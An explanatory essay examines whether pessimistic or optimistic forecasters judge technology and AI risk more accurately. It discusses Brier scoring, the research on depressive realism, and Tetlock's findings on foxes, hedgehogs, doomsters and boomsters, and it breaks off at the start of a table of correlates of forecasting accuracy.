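# Whether pessimistic forecasters are more accurate than optimistic ones on technology risk

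## What pessimism means and how forecasts are scored

People who estimate the dangers of new technologies often disagree, especially about artificial intelligence (AI). In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a February 2026 poll of 59 people prominent in AI safety, estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%. Readers who cannot check the arguments behind such estimates tend to judge the people who gave them instead. Some trust the more pessimistic experts because they think optimists ignore danger, while others dismiss those experts as alarmists. Both reactions assume an answer to the factual question of whether people who expect bad outcomes forecast better or worse than people who expect good ones.

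Public debate mostly skips that claim and sorts people into camps, as in the Euronews headline *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismissed warnings of extinction as "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". The economist Carlo Favero, in *Why Pessimists Always Win*, draws on finance to argue more generally that psychological and media biases reward whoever always predicts the worst. If Favero is right, a pessimist's reputation is poor evidence of accuracy, and researchers have to measure accuracy directly. To do that, they need to define who counts as a pessimist and choose a way to score forecasts.

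### Four meanings of the word

Psychologists mostly use "pessimism" to mean dispositional pessimism, a person's general tendency to expect bad outcomes. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire called the revised Life Orientation Test. *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward* describes how people rate from 0 to 4 how far they agree with six statements (plus some filler), including "If something can go wrong for me, it will". That statement is about the person's own life. Someone can expect their own life to go well and the planet to be ruined, or the reverse, so a score on this test does not determine what a person will predict about reactors or AI systems.

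A forecast is gloomy if it gives a bad event a higher probability than other forecasters do, whether or not it is correct. If one engineer puts the chance of a failure at 40% and the rest of the team puts it at 10%, the engineer's forecast is gloomy even if 40% is correct.

Forecasters have a pessimism bias if they give bad events higher probabilities, on average, than the rate at which those events happen, so only outcomes can show the bias. The political scientist Andrew Little measures pessimism this way in *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, comparing the average probability that experts gave to bad political events with the share of those events that occurred. If 40% of failures like the one in the example happen, the engineer has no bias and the colleagues are too optimistic by 30 percentage points.

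Psychologists make the same distinction for optimism, between a disposition and an error. *Optimism, Agency, and Success* quotes a definition of optimism bias as an "erroneous" belief that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than the facts suggest. *Distinct Routes to Understand the Relationship Between Dispositional Optimism and Life Satisfaction* adds that the disposition and the error differ both conceptually and empirically. Applying a finding about one to the other therefore requires further evidence.

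The remaining meaning of pessimism is doubt that a technology will work soon. Commentators use it when they call someone a pessimist about fusion power or self-driving cars. The opposite is a fast-progress forecast, which predicts that a technology will advance quickly, whether the forecaster welcomes or dreads this.

People who doubt that AI will advance quickly tend to be less afraid of the outcome. A person who expects AI to stall has little reason to expect it to overthrow anyone, and people who fear catastrophe often do so because they expect very capable systems soon. In the February 2026 poll, respondents who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) earlier tended to give a higher risk, but the link was weak. The poll defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The correlation between date and risk was only −0.25, so the dates account for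 about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. All the respondents were attending a summit on existential risk, and a group that included people who expect no AGI this century might show a stronger link.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts that are conditional on the speed of AI progress up to 2030. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means an event that, within five years, kills more than 10% of the people alive. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

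The label "AI pessimist" can apply both to someone who thinks AI systems will soon surpass us and kill us and to someone who thinks they will disappoint their investors. People also use "doomer" inconsistently. Some reserve it for those who put the chance of extinction above 80%, while others apply it to anyone who takes a 5% chance seriously. Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims that current methods will soon reach human-level intelligence, is hard to classify because he dismisses extinction by 2030 but insists in the same article that AI is already doing harm.

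When an AI system passes a test years earlier than expected, forecasters who predicted fast progress deserve credit for that prediction. They deserve the same credit whether they expected the outcome to be good or disastrous, because the test result doesn't yet show which outcome will happen.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because someone who gives an event a 30% chance and then sees it happen may have been well informed but unlucky. Scoring therefore uses collections of resolved questions, those whose answers are now known, which can show two separate strengths in a forecaster.

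Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance, about a tenth occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. The economist Jason Collins explains both in *Expert Political judgment*, an account of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts. He points out that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be noncommittal. If it rains on a fifth of days, a forecaster who says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

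The Brier score puts the two together in one number. It is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. For yes-or-no events, the score is identical to mean squared error.

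Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, illustrate it with the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2016. A forecaster who gave a 60% chance that he would stay scores 0.16 if he stays and 0.36 if he goes. (Glenn Brier's original version of 1950 adds the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure, so scores from different studies need a check before anyone compares them.)

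Squaring the gap has a useful consequence. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but announces q. The score the forecaster should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster announces, and the first is smallest when q equals p. Raising an estimate to sound prudent, or lowering it to sound sensible, can only make the expected score worse. Provided the questions resolve, the Brier score therefore penalises the exaggerations that Favero complains of, which newspapers may reward.

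### How the list of questions picks the winner

Suppose a pessimist and an optimist forecast the same ten possible bad events. The pessimist gives each event a 45% chance of happening, and the optimist gives each a 15% chance.

If two of the events happen, the gloomy forecaster's score is (2 × 0.55² + 8 × 0.45²) / 10 = 0.2225. The hopeful forecaster's is (2 × 0.85² + 8 × 0.15²) / 10 = 0.1625, which is better. If six happen, the gloomy forecaster scores better.

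| Bad events that happen, out of ten | Gloomy forecaster (45%) | Hopeful forecaster (15%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2225 | 0.1625 |
| 3 | 0.2325 | 0.2325 |
| 6 | 0.2625 | 0.4425 |

The two forecasters tie when three in ten events happen because 30% is halfway between their forecasts of 15% and 45%. The pessimist scores better above that rate, and the optimist scores better below it. Neither knows anything about the individual events, and both give the same forecast in every row, so the difference in results comes entirely from the base rate, the share of such events that happen.

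The choice of questions therefore strongly affects whether optimists or pessimists look more accurate. A list of what commentators feared in a given year will include many things that never happened, which makes optimists look better, while a list compiled afterwards from disasters that people had correctly predicted makes pessimists look better. This can happen even when the people compiling the lists are honest. A claim that either group has the better record is close to worthless unless we know how the events were chosen.

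A forecaster can also have a large bias and still score well. A third forecaster, facing the same ten events, gives 85% to the two that happen and 35% to the other eight. The average forecast is again 45%, which is 25 percentage points too high, so this person has the same pessimism bias as the first gloomy forecaster. But the Brier score is 0.1025, easily the best of the three, because good discrimination more than offsets the bias. Such a forecaster would be worth listening to on which dangers to worry about, even if a careful listener lowered all the probabilities.

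### Expecting the worst and expecting change

Forecasters can also look pessimistic because they overestimate the chance of change in general. Most questions about bad events are about change, such as whether a war will start, a government will fall or a nuclear plant will melt down, and the answer is no if nothing happens. They will therefore overestimate the chance of bad events even if they are not pessimists.

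The effect can be large where change is rare. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) revisited forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, over spans of 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose these subjects because their base rates of change are low. "No change" is usually right on such questions, so forecasters inclined to predict upheaval start at a disadvantage, whether they expect a civil war or a peaceful reunification. The problem also arises on other subjects. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that simple extrapolations from the recent past outperformed Tetlock's experts.

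Questions about good events can separate a lean toward bad outcomes from a habit of overpredicting change. Suppose two forecasters each give bad changes a 45% chance, and 20% of them happen. Both forecasters are 25 points too high, so questions about bad events alone can't distinguish them. The first also gives 45% to good changes, such as peace treaties and cures, and 20% of those happen too. This forecaster overpredicts change by 25 points, with no lean toward the bad. The second gives good changes 10%, which is 10 points too low. Half the difference between the second forecaster's two errors (+25 and −10), 17.5 points, measures the lean toward bad outcomes. Half their sum, 7.5 points, measures how much the forecaster overpredicts change.

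Overpredicting change can also make a forecaster look optimistic, because some bad outcomes are continuations, such as a famine that drags on or a dictator who stays in office. In a fast-moving field, expecting change is a good bet. A forecaster who foresaw large upheavals from AI, both good and bad, could do well on questions about either kind by expecting change, whether or not they were pessimistic.

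### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison of pessimists with optimists would ask the same people about good, bad and neutral events. As Little acknowledges, that analysis lacks such a comparison. Of the 82 events in the surveys it used, only nine were not plainly bad for democracy, too few to show whether the experts did worse on bad events than on others.

Psychologists disagree about whether a standard experiment measures optimism, and the dispute depends on results for neutral events, which are neither good nor bad. In the experiment, people estimate their own chance of some misfortune, learn the average rate, and estimate again. Many researchers have found that people revise more after good news than after bad. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported a similar pattern for neutral events, which would suggest that the procedure can produce it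 without any optimism. Garrett and Sharot (2023) then ran the original task with neutral events, found no such bias, and attributed the earlier result to statistical errors and confounds.

When events are rare, the test also needs more resolved questions than one might guess. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a long series of unrelated dangers a 10% chance, another gives each 2%, and the first is exactly right. The expected difference between their Brier scores is only 0.0064. By the usual rule of two standard errors, about 225 dangers would have to resolve before that difference could be distinguished from luck. But dangers are seldom unrelated, so ten feared consequences of one election should not be counted as ten separate trials. Little warns that the outcomes of political events almost certainly move together, which makes it hard to say how much of a gap could be due to chance.

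No forecasting questions about the largest AI risks have resolved yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this point about AGI, a one-time event that had not occurred. It adds that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions, such as a benchmark score by a given year, may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. Extinction forecasts are even harder to score, because nobody would be left to score one that came true. Evidence on whether pessimism improves accuracy therefore has to come from other questions, and how far it applies to these risks has to be judged case by case.

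Finally, researchers have to measure forecasters' disposition separately, ideally before they forecast. Otherwise "pessimist" just means someone who gave high risk estimates, and the comparison tests those estimates rather than temperament. The big forecasting tournaments have the resolved questions needed for this comparison. Mellers and colleagues drew on more than a million forecasts about over 500 events. They also tested their volunteers for intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness and enjoyment of hard problems, all of which correlated with accuracy, but they report no measure of optimism or pessimism.

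## Experiments on whether depressed people judge more accurately

Psychologists who study depression measure people's mood, ask them for judgments, and check those judgments against a known answer, which the organisers of forecasting tournaments mostly have not done. This research produced the best-known scientific case for trusting pessimists, a theory called depressive realism. According to the theory, most people are slightly too optimistic, and depressed people judge some things more accurately because they lack this optimism.

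Depression and dispositional pessimism overlap but are not the same. *Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure* reports correlations of 0.40 or more between the severity of depressive symptoms and the tendency to think that bad events are likely to happen to oneself and good events are not. A correlation of 0.40 leaves about 84% of the variation in that tendency unexplained, so many people can have it without being depressed.

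### The button and the green light

The theory goes back to a 1979 paper by the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Yvonne Abramson, who tested 288 undergraduates. Half had scored as depressed on the Beck Depression Inventory, a symptom questionnaire. *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that the students reported their own symptoms. The students classed as depressed had high scores but may never have been diagnosed.

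Each student sat in front of a button and a green light. On every trial the student chose whether to press the button and then saw whether the light came on. After a series of trials, the student estimated how much control the button gave over the light, from none to complete. The student also estimated how often the light came on after a press and how often without one.

Alloy and Abramson knew the right answer because they had set both of those rates themselves. True control is the difference between them:

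Control = P(light | press) − P(light | no press)

If the light comes on after 75% of presses and 25% of trials without a press, the student has 50% control. If it comes on 75% of the time whether or not the student presses, the student has no control, even though most presses seem to work.

They ran four experiments, and in the last two the students could win or lose money depending on the light.

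| Experiment | Did the button affect the light? | What differed between students | Estimates by nondepressed students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | How much control they had | Accurate |
| 2 | No | How often the light came on | Too high when it came on often |
| 3 | No | Whether they won or lost money | Too high when they won |
| 4 | Yes | Whether they won or lost money | Too low when they lost |

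The depressed students were fairly accurate in all four experiments, but *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* notes that when the button did nothing, their ratings were still above zero, though closer to it than the other students' ratings.

These results surprised the experimenters, who were testing the theory of learned helplessness. It holds that depressed people have come to believe that their actions make no difference, so the depressed students should have underestimated their control whenever the button worked, but they did not. The nondepressed students made the errors, mostly in ways that flattered them. They took credit for winnings they had not caused and denied responsibility for losses they had partly caused.

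### Other explanations for the result

The errors in the second experiment are an example of the outcome-density effect. People tend to think they have more control over an outcome when it happens often, although its frequency alone is no evidence of control. *The sad truth about depressive realism* (Allan, Siegel and Hannah, 2007) describes the reported difference between the groups as a difference in this effect, which nondepressed people show and depressed people show little or not at all. At least two explanations for this difference do not require depressed people to have better judgment.

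One explanation is that depressed people press the button less. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* sets out this account, which Blanco and colleagues had proposed earlier. Suppose there are 40 trials and the light comes on in 75% of them whatever anyone does. An active student who presses 36 times will see the light after about 27 presses, but will have only four trials without a press for comparison. One more dark trial than expected among those four cuts the apparent rate from 75% to 50%. A more passive student who presses 20 times will see about 15 lights with a press and 15 without, which makes it fairly obvious that the button does nothing.

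The passive student gets better evidence by accident, and an active student who sampled the two options evenly would get the same evidence. This explanation also fits standard theories of learning, in which each coincidence between an action and an outcome strengthens the apparent link between them. If passivity explains the whole effect, it should not help forecasters, who mostly watch events they cannot influence.

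The other explanation is that depressed people give low answers to most questions about themselves, so their answers are right by coincidence when they have no control. Similarly, the hypothetical forecaster in the previous section did well only because bad events were common. Researchers can test this explanation by giving people real control and seeing whether their estimates go up.

Alloy and Abramson's depressed students passed that check, but patients diagnosed with major depression later failed it. In *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010), the patients underestimated their control when they had some, and their judgments were consistently more negative than those of nondepressed people. They were less likely to overestimate control when they had none, but largely because they gave lower estimates of how many rewards they had received, so a negative view of the evidence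 helped them reach the right answer.

Studies of confidence support the same conclusion. According to *Postdecision Evidence Integration and Depressive Symptoms*, depressed patients are about twice as likely as healthy people to rate their own performance below chance after a task. A person who guesses on a two-choice test will get about half the answers right, so a rating below that is usually too low.

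The 1979 result is also sensitive to small changes in the procedure. In a 1985 study quoted in *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, Victor Benassi and Heiki Mahler repeated the task with an observer in the room. The depressed students then rated their own control higher than the nondepressed students rated theirs. A general ability to judge accurately would probably not disappear because someone else was watching.

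### Pooled results and the 2022 replication

Moore and Fresco (2012), in *Depressive realism*, combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants in the first meta-analysis of the subject. They found an overall Cohen's *d* of −0.07. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and a negative value here means that depressed people were more realistic. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen depressed person would be more realistic than a randomly chosen non-depressed person about 52% of the time.

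Both groups were too positive on average, the depressed by 0.14 and the nondepressed by 0.29, so even the depressed participants were mildly optimistic. This fits the core of the theory, since they were closer to the truth by making the same error to a smaller degree. But it is not evidence that people who are more pessimistic than the facts justify judge more accurately.

The effect was also smaller in studies with better measurements. It was −0.15 in studies without an objective standard of reality and −0.03 in studies with one. Without such a standard, researchers can show that depressed people are more negative but can't really show that they are right. Moore and Fresco also found that the effect varied with how researchers identified depression. It was about 0.16 in size when participants filled in questionnaires and 0.04 when researchers used structured interviews.

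Ten years later a team that included Don Moore, who studies overconfidence at the University of California, Berkeley, went back to the original task. By then other researchers had cited the 1979 paper more than 2,000 times. In Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, Moore worried that people were building theories and policies on an effect that might not exist.

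Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, tested 246 workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks and 134 undergraduates. They registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. They asked participants to estimate their control both during the task and at the end, so that they could compare the estimates, and measured overconfidence in a separate task. They found no evidence that depressive symptoms were related to either the illusion of control or overconfidence. According to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*, online workers with more symptoms overestimated their control, which is the opposite of the 1979 finding, while symptoms did not predict any particular bias among the undergraduates.

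Alloy rejected the conclusion, objecting in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* that the team had repeated only the second of the four experiments, which had produced the least robust findings. She also said that depressive realism had appeared only under certain conditions, and that the claim that depressed people see the world more accurately was "too broad and general a statement".

Alloy's first objection has some force. The second experiment involved no money, so the 2022 study does not show whether depressed people judge better when they stand to win or lose something. Its 380 participants were also too few to reliably detect an effect as small as the 2012 average, since a study would need roughly 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The replication is better evidence against a difference as large as the one in 1979, which showed up in experiments that averaged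 72 students each. Alloy's second objection defends a narrower version of the theory, not the broad claim needed to cite depressive realism in favour of pessimistic forecasters.

The newest and largest meta-analysis, *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), combined 151 samples totalling about 33,000 people. It found that depressed people were slightly less accurate on average, with an effect of 0.09 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's *d*. They tended to do better on tasks that concerned themselves, judgments of control and analytically complex problems. They tended to do worse when the task was simple or did not concern them, when social information was ambiguous, or when their depression was severe.

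*Lingnan University joint study shows that a depressive mood may encourage sound judgment*, a press release in Asia Research News about the same analysis, gives a more flattering impression, as its title suggests. It also describes two of the tasks. In one, people watched video clips and tried to work out who was lying, and those in a depressed mood did better. In another, people judged strangers' emotions from recordings, and the depressed participants did worse, mainly those with severe symptoms.

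An average over such different tasks depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose to run. Yeung and colleagues also noticed that distortion appeared more often in studies that did not mention depressive realism. Researchers interested in the theory may have chosen tasks that suited it, or may have been readier to publish results that agreed with it. The two meta-analyses' averages, −0.07 and 0.09, give little reason to expect a depressed person to judge better or worse on an untested task.

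### Predictions about real events

Unlike a participant in the button task, a forecaster estimates something that hasn't happened yet and usually gets no practice trials. A 1989 review by Keith Dobson and Renée-Louise Franche found that the evidence for depressive realism weakened as studies became more like everyday life, and studies of predictions support this finding.

Alloy and Ahrens (1987), in *Depression and Pessimism for the Future*, found that depressed people made more pessimistic predictions than nondepressed people who had the same information. Their experiment examined how people used statistics they were given, which is closer to a risk analyst's work than pressing a button is.

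In 1991 David Dunning and Amber Story asked students to predict events in their own academic and social lives and to say how confident they were in each prediction. Both depressed and nondepressed students were overconfident, but the depressed students were more so, because fewer of their predictions came true. They predicted unusual events more often, which usually didn't happen, and their predictions of good events were less likely to be right. Depressed students may have had fewer good things happen to them, which would justify some of their pessimism and explain why their hopeful predictions were more often wrong.

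*Depressive symptoms are associated with unrealistic negative predictions of future life events* (Strunk, Lopez and DeRubeis, 2006) measured whether people's predictions erred towards pessimism or optimism. The 153 participants, recruited through online announcements, estimated the probability of 40 events over the next 30 days and later reported which had happened. People with many depressive symptoms were clearly biased towards pessimism. Those with few symptoms leaned towards optimism, but not by enough to rule out chance, and those with mild symptoms showed no consistent bias.

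Mild depression is not necessarily the ideal state for a forecaster, even if mildly depressed people show no average bias. If bias shifts from optimism to pessimism as depression increases, it has to pass through zero somewhere, and people at that point need no special insight. A different list of events could move the point. People with no average bias can also forecast badly. Someone who is 20 percentage points too high on half the events and 20 points too low on the rest has no average bias, but those errors add 0.04 to their expected Brier score. Strunk and colleagues found that people with more symptoms were generally less precise about undesirable events, which matter most for estimates of risk.

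*Moderators of the Relationship between Cognitive Bias and Depressive Symptoms*, a 2007 study at Ohio State University, partly confirmed the result. It found the same relation between symptoms and biased predictions among women but not among men. The sex difference disappeared when participants instead predicted how a friend or partner would rate them, so it may have been due more to the particular list of events than to anything about men.

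In 2026, Joseph Maffly-Kipp and colleagues, again including Daniel Strunk, followed with a larger study of 372 adults who had either very high or very low levels of depressive symptoms. According to Dolan (2026), in *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, participants estimated the chance of 20 good and 20 bad everyday events, such as a leisure trip or a headache, in the coming month. They repeated the survey one and two months later, each time also reporting which events had happened since the last one.

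The depressed participants underestimated how often good events would occur, and the least depressed participants overestimated it, so neither group appeared realistic. Depressed participants also made less accurate predictions about bad events, but their errors were not consistently pessimistic. This second result matters for arguments about risk because forecasts of disaster are predictions about bad events.

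Maffly-Kipp's team also studied how participants revised their expectations. When something good happened, depressed participants readily raised their expectations for the next month, but they had often lowered them again by the third survey. Their revised expectations about bad events were much less likely to change back. A forecaster who behaved like this would be slow to give up a fear after the evidence for it had gone. But the study covered only three months of ordinary life, and nobody has shown that experts revise their estimates of large-scale risks in the same way.

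In all of these studies, people predict events in their own lives, and in most, the same people report what happened. Mood could affect the reports as well as the predictions. For example, a depressed person might remember a tense conversation with a partner as a conflict, while someone else might forget it. Predictions about events in the wider world avoid this problem because anyone can look up the outcome.

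Jain, Bearden and Filipowicz (2013), in *Depression and forecast accuracy*, tested whether depression affects forecasting accuracy, using the 2010 football World Cup. Participants gave probabilities for the tournament's results in two waves, before and during the competition. The more depressed participants were less accurate in both waves and on several measures, mainly because their probabilities were further from base rates, especially for events with low base rates.

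The average team in a tournament of 32 has about a 3% chance of winning. An estimate that ignores this figure can be only slightly too low but far too high, so neglecting a low base rate will usually produce an overestimate. Dunning and Story's depressed students made a similar mistake when they predicted unusual events in their own lives. But an underdog's victory is bad news only to people who support the favourite, so the World Cup result looks more like overpredicting change than a tendency to expect bad outcomes.

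Some evidence from finance points the other way. *The up side of being down* examines company earnings forecasts that members of the public submit to the website Estimize, and finds a link between milder forms of depression and greater accuracy. The proposed explanation is that depression offsets the optimism that inflates many earnings forecasts and encourages people to work through information slowly. However, the paper measures depression using Gallup's surveys of the population, not the people who made the forecasts. Forecasts may have improved when depression was more common even if depressed forecasters were no more accurate than others. The World Cup study is better evidence about individuals because it measured mood and accuracy in the same people.

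### What applies to experts who estimate risk

The participants in these experiments were students, patients and members of the public, selected or ranked by depressive symptoms. None of the experiments tested experts on the dangers of a technology. An expert can make a gloomy forecast without being depressed, and the results for severely depressed patients would not apply to a healthy person who habitually expects the worst.

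Depressive realism has its best support in tasks where people judge their own control, whereas estimating the probability that a new technology will cause a disaster mostly means judging the outside world. Yeung and colleagues' findings are mixed for technology risk. It is analytically complex, which in their data favours people in a depressed mood, but it does not concern the forecaster personally and often depends on ambiguous information about how other people will behave, both of which put them at a disadvantage. In the World Cup study, the closest test of forecasting outside events, depression made people's forecasts worse.

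Even on the most favourable reading, these experiments would help very little with choosing between experts. In the 2012 meta-analysis, depressed people's advantage amounted to being more accurate than non-depressed people in 52 comparisons out of 100, which is far too small to settle disagreements as wide as those among AI safety leaders. The studies do not justify trusting cheerful experts either, since the least depressed people in the 2026 study of everyday events were too optimistic about their own lives.

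The 1979 task resembles one part of risk assessment, in which developers judge whether their own safeguards work. Suppose a company adds a safety check to a system that would run without incident on 99% of days anyway. After a few months, the company has seen a long series of safe days with the check in place, much as an active student saw the light follow most presses. Those days are weak evidence that the check does anything. The rate of incidents without the check would be better evidence, and the company could perhaps measure it on a test system where a failure would do no harm. If people building a technology are as prone to the outcome-density effect as nondepressed students were, they will tend to overrate their own precautions, and outsiders will have reason to be less confident in those precautions. That reason depends on who built the safeguard and what comparisons they ran, so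 it would apply as much to a gloomy developer who never switched the check off as to a cheerful one.

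## Tetlock's record of optimists and pessimists among political experts

Philip Tetlock's study of political experts tested people whose work involved forecasting, unlike the experiments on depression. He collected predictions from 284 experts over about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He also recorded how hopeful each expert was about the world's prospects. Readers of the book disagree about what he found.

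### The experts and their questions

In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, Gardner and Tetlock (2011) describe the experts as economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Most had a doctorate, and the group averaged 12 years of experience. Together they made roughly 28,000 predictions. In 1988, for example, Tetlock asked whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev.

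A typical question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. As Collins explains, a government's position might weaken, stay the same or strengthen, and economic growth might fall below, within or above a stated band. Tetlock then scored each expert on calibration and discrimination.

This format is close to the fair test described earlier because the same people judged changes for the better, changes for the worse and no change.

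On average, Tetlock's experts barely beat a "chimp", a baseline that assigns equal probability to each of three possible outcomes. The economist Bryan Caplan objects that the question format makes the chimp look better than it should, because nobody could lose points by predicting something absurd, such as growth of a million per cent. Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for the general public, did far worse than the experts.

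### What experts believed and how they reasoned

In a review of the book for CXO Advisory, Steve LeCompte lists three scales of opinion on which Tetlock compared the experts: left to right, realist to idealist, and optimist to pessimist. Some of the pessimists, whom Tetlock called "doomsters", thought the world was running out of everything, while the "boomsters" thought people could find affordable substitutes for whatever ran short.

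The scale measured opinions about growth and scarcity, not dispositional pessimism. The pessimism it captured is closer to a habit of making gloomy forecasts about the world.

Tetlock also placed the experts on a scale of thinking style from "hedgehogs" to "foxes", terms he borrowed from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain as much as possible with one big idea and often call things certain or impossible. Foxes combine many smaller ideas, look for evidence against their own view and talk in probabilities. Foxes scored better on both calibration and discrimination.

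A committed doomster or boomster could be a hedgehog, since each makes events fit a single theory. A fox could also expect scarcity, but would treat it as one consideration among several.

### Three accounts of the result

Tetlock found that optimists did no better or worse than pessimists, according to the published summary of his 2007 talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*. He and Dan Gardner write again in *Superforecasting* (2015), which Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* quotes at length, that optimism and pessimism did not separate experts with some foresight from those with none.

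Other readers of Tetlock's book reached different conclusions. A 2006 review on the blog Bayesian Investor says optimists tended to be more accurate, though the reviewer doubted this would hold for predictions of software release dates. Swedroe (2015), in *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs*, also says optimists tended to be more accurate, but some of the column's wording is so close to the blog's that it may not be an independent reading of the book. LeCompte reports that moderates were more accurate than extremists at both ends of the scale.

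None of these accounts gives a correlation or the size of any gap, but they can all be true. If accuracy is highest in the middle of the scale from optimism to pessimism and falls toward both ends, the average optimist and the average pessimist can score the same. A small advantage for optimists could then come from the period when Tetlock asked his questions.

As a made-up example, suppose that things stay the same half the time, get better a quarter of the time, and get worse a quarter of the time. The expected Brier scores below add up the squared differences between the forecast probability and the result for all three outcomes, so the scale runs from 0 to 2.

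| Forecaster | Better / same / worse | Balanced period (25% / 50% / 25%) | Improving period (35% / 50% / 15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 25% / 50% / 25% | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Extreme optimist | 50% / 40% / 10% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Extreme pessimist | 10% / 40% / 50% | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| "Chimp" | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.667 | 0.667 |

In the balanced period, the extreme optimist and the extreme pessimist both score worse than random guessing, by the same amount. When improvements become more common, the optimist scores better than random guessing without having learned anything, and the pessimist falls further below it. The moderate scores best in both periods.

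Tetlock's summary deserves the most weight on the overall comparison because he had the data and gave the same summary twice, eight years apart. Holding an extreme view probably made experts less accurate, and whether the view was optimistic or pessimistic probably made little or no difference.

### Why both extremes lost accuracy

LeCompte's review explains that extreme optimists overestimated the chance of change for the better, and extreme pessimists the chance of change for the worse. Like experts in general, both groups therefore gave too little probability to the status quo, but each also leaned toward one direction of change.

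The Bayesian Investor reviewer could not find a definition of "extremist" in the book and wondered whether it meant the people who predicted the most change, which would make the explanation circular. LeCompte describes extremism as a position on the scales of opinion, which avoids that problem.

According to LeCompte, extreme views slightly helped foxes and badly hurt hedgehogs, which may be related to how the two groups changed their minds. Tetlock compared the experts' revisions with those required by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. When events went against their forecasts, foxes made 59% of the required revision and hedgehogs only 19%. When events confirmed their forecasts, foxes made 60% and hedgehogs 80%.

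Foxes responded about equally to good and bad news for their theories, so evenly mixed evidence would leave their confidence roughly unchanged, but it would make a hedgehog more confident. A doomster who reasons like a hedgehog can therefore become more pessimistic even when half of their predictions fail.

Experts also commonly defended their failed forecasts as "the right mistake", because it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for this defence, and hedgehogs still did worse than foxes. People often make the same argument in debates about technological risk. False alarms can be less harmful than missed disasters, but this justifies taking precautions against unlikely events rather than calling them likely.

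Hedgehogs did much better as a group than individually. Collins reports that the average of all their forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, and that it beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. The foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Boomsters and doomsters err in opposite directions, so averaging cancels much of their error. A panel made up entirely of doomsters would presumably lose most of that benefit.

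Foxes were especially prone to overestimating probabilities when a question was split into detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, and then split the question into scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. The probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 1. The experts' estimates did for the simple question, but for the detailed scenarios they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes. According to LeCompte, imagining a scenario made it seem likelier, and the effect was stronger when the scenario involved change. An analyst who lists many detailed ways for a technology to cause a disaster could therefore arrive at a gloomier forecast without any new evidence.

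People who remember only hedgehogs' successes will also get the wrong impression of them. The summary of Tetlock's talk lists some of their far-out predictions that came true, including civil war in Yugoslavia and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. It also lists predictions that failed, including a global depression, a nuclear attack by a developing country and the Dow Jones index reaching 36,000.

### What predicted accuracy in the Good Judgment Project

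Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) point out in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that Tetlock's experts had no training in probability and little clear feedback. From 2011 the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, gave volunteers both and competed in a tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. Moore and colleagues found that these volunteers were overconfident by only about 3%, and that an hour of training halved their overconfidence for the following year.

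In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) looked for the traits and habits of the best forecasters. They analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years. The table gives correlations with accuracy, with signs reversed so that a higher number means better forecasts.

| Trait, habit or condition | Correlation with accuracy |
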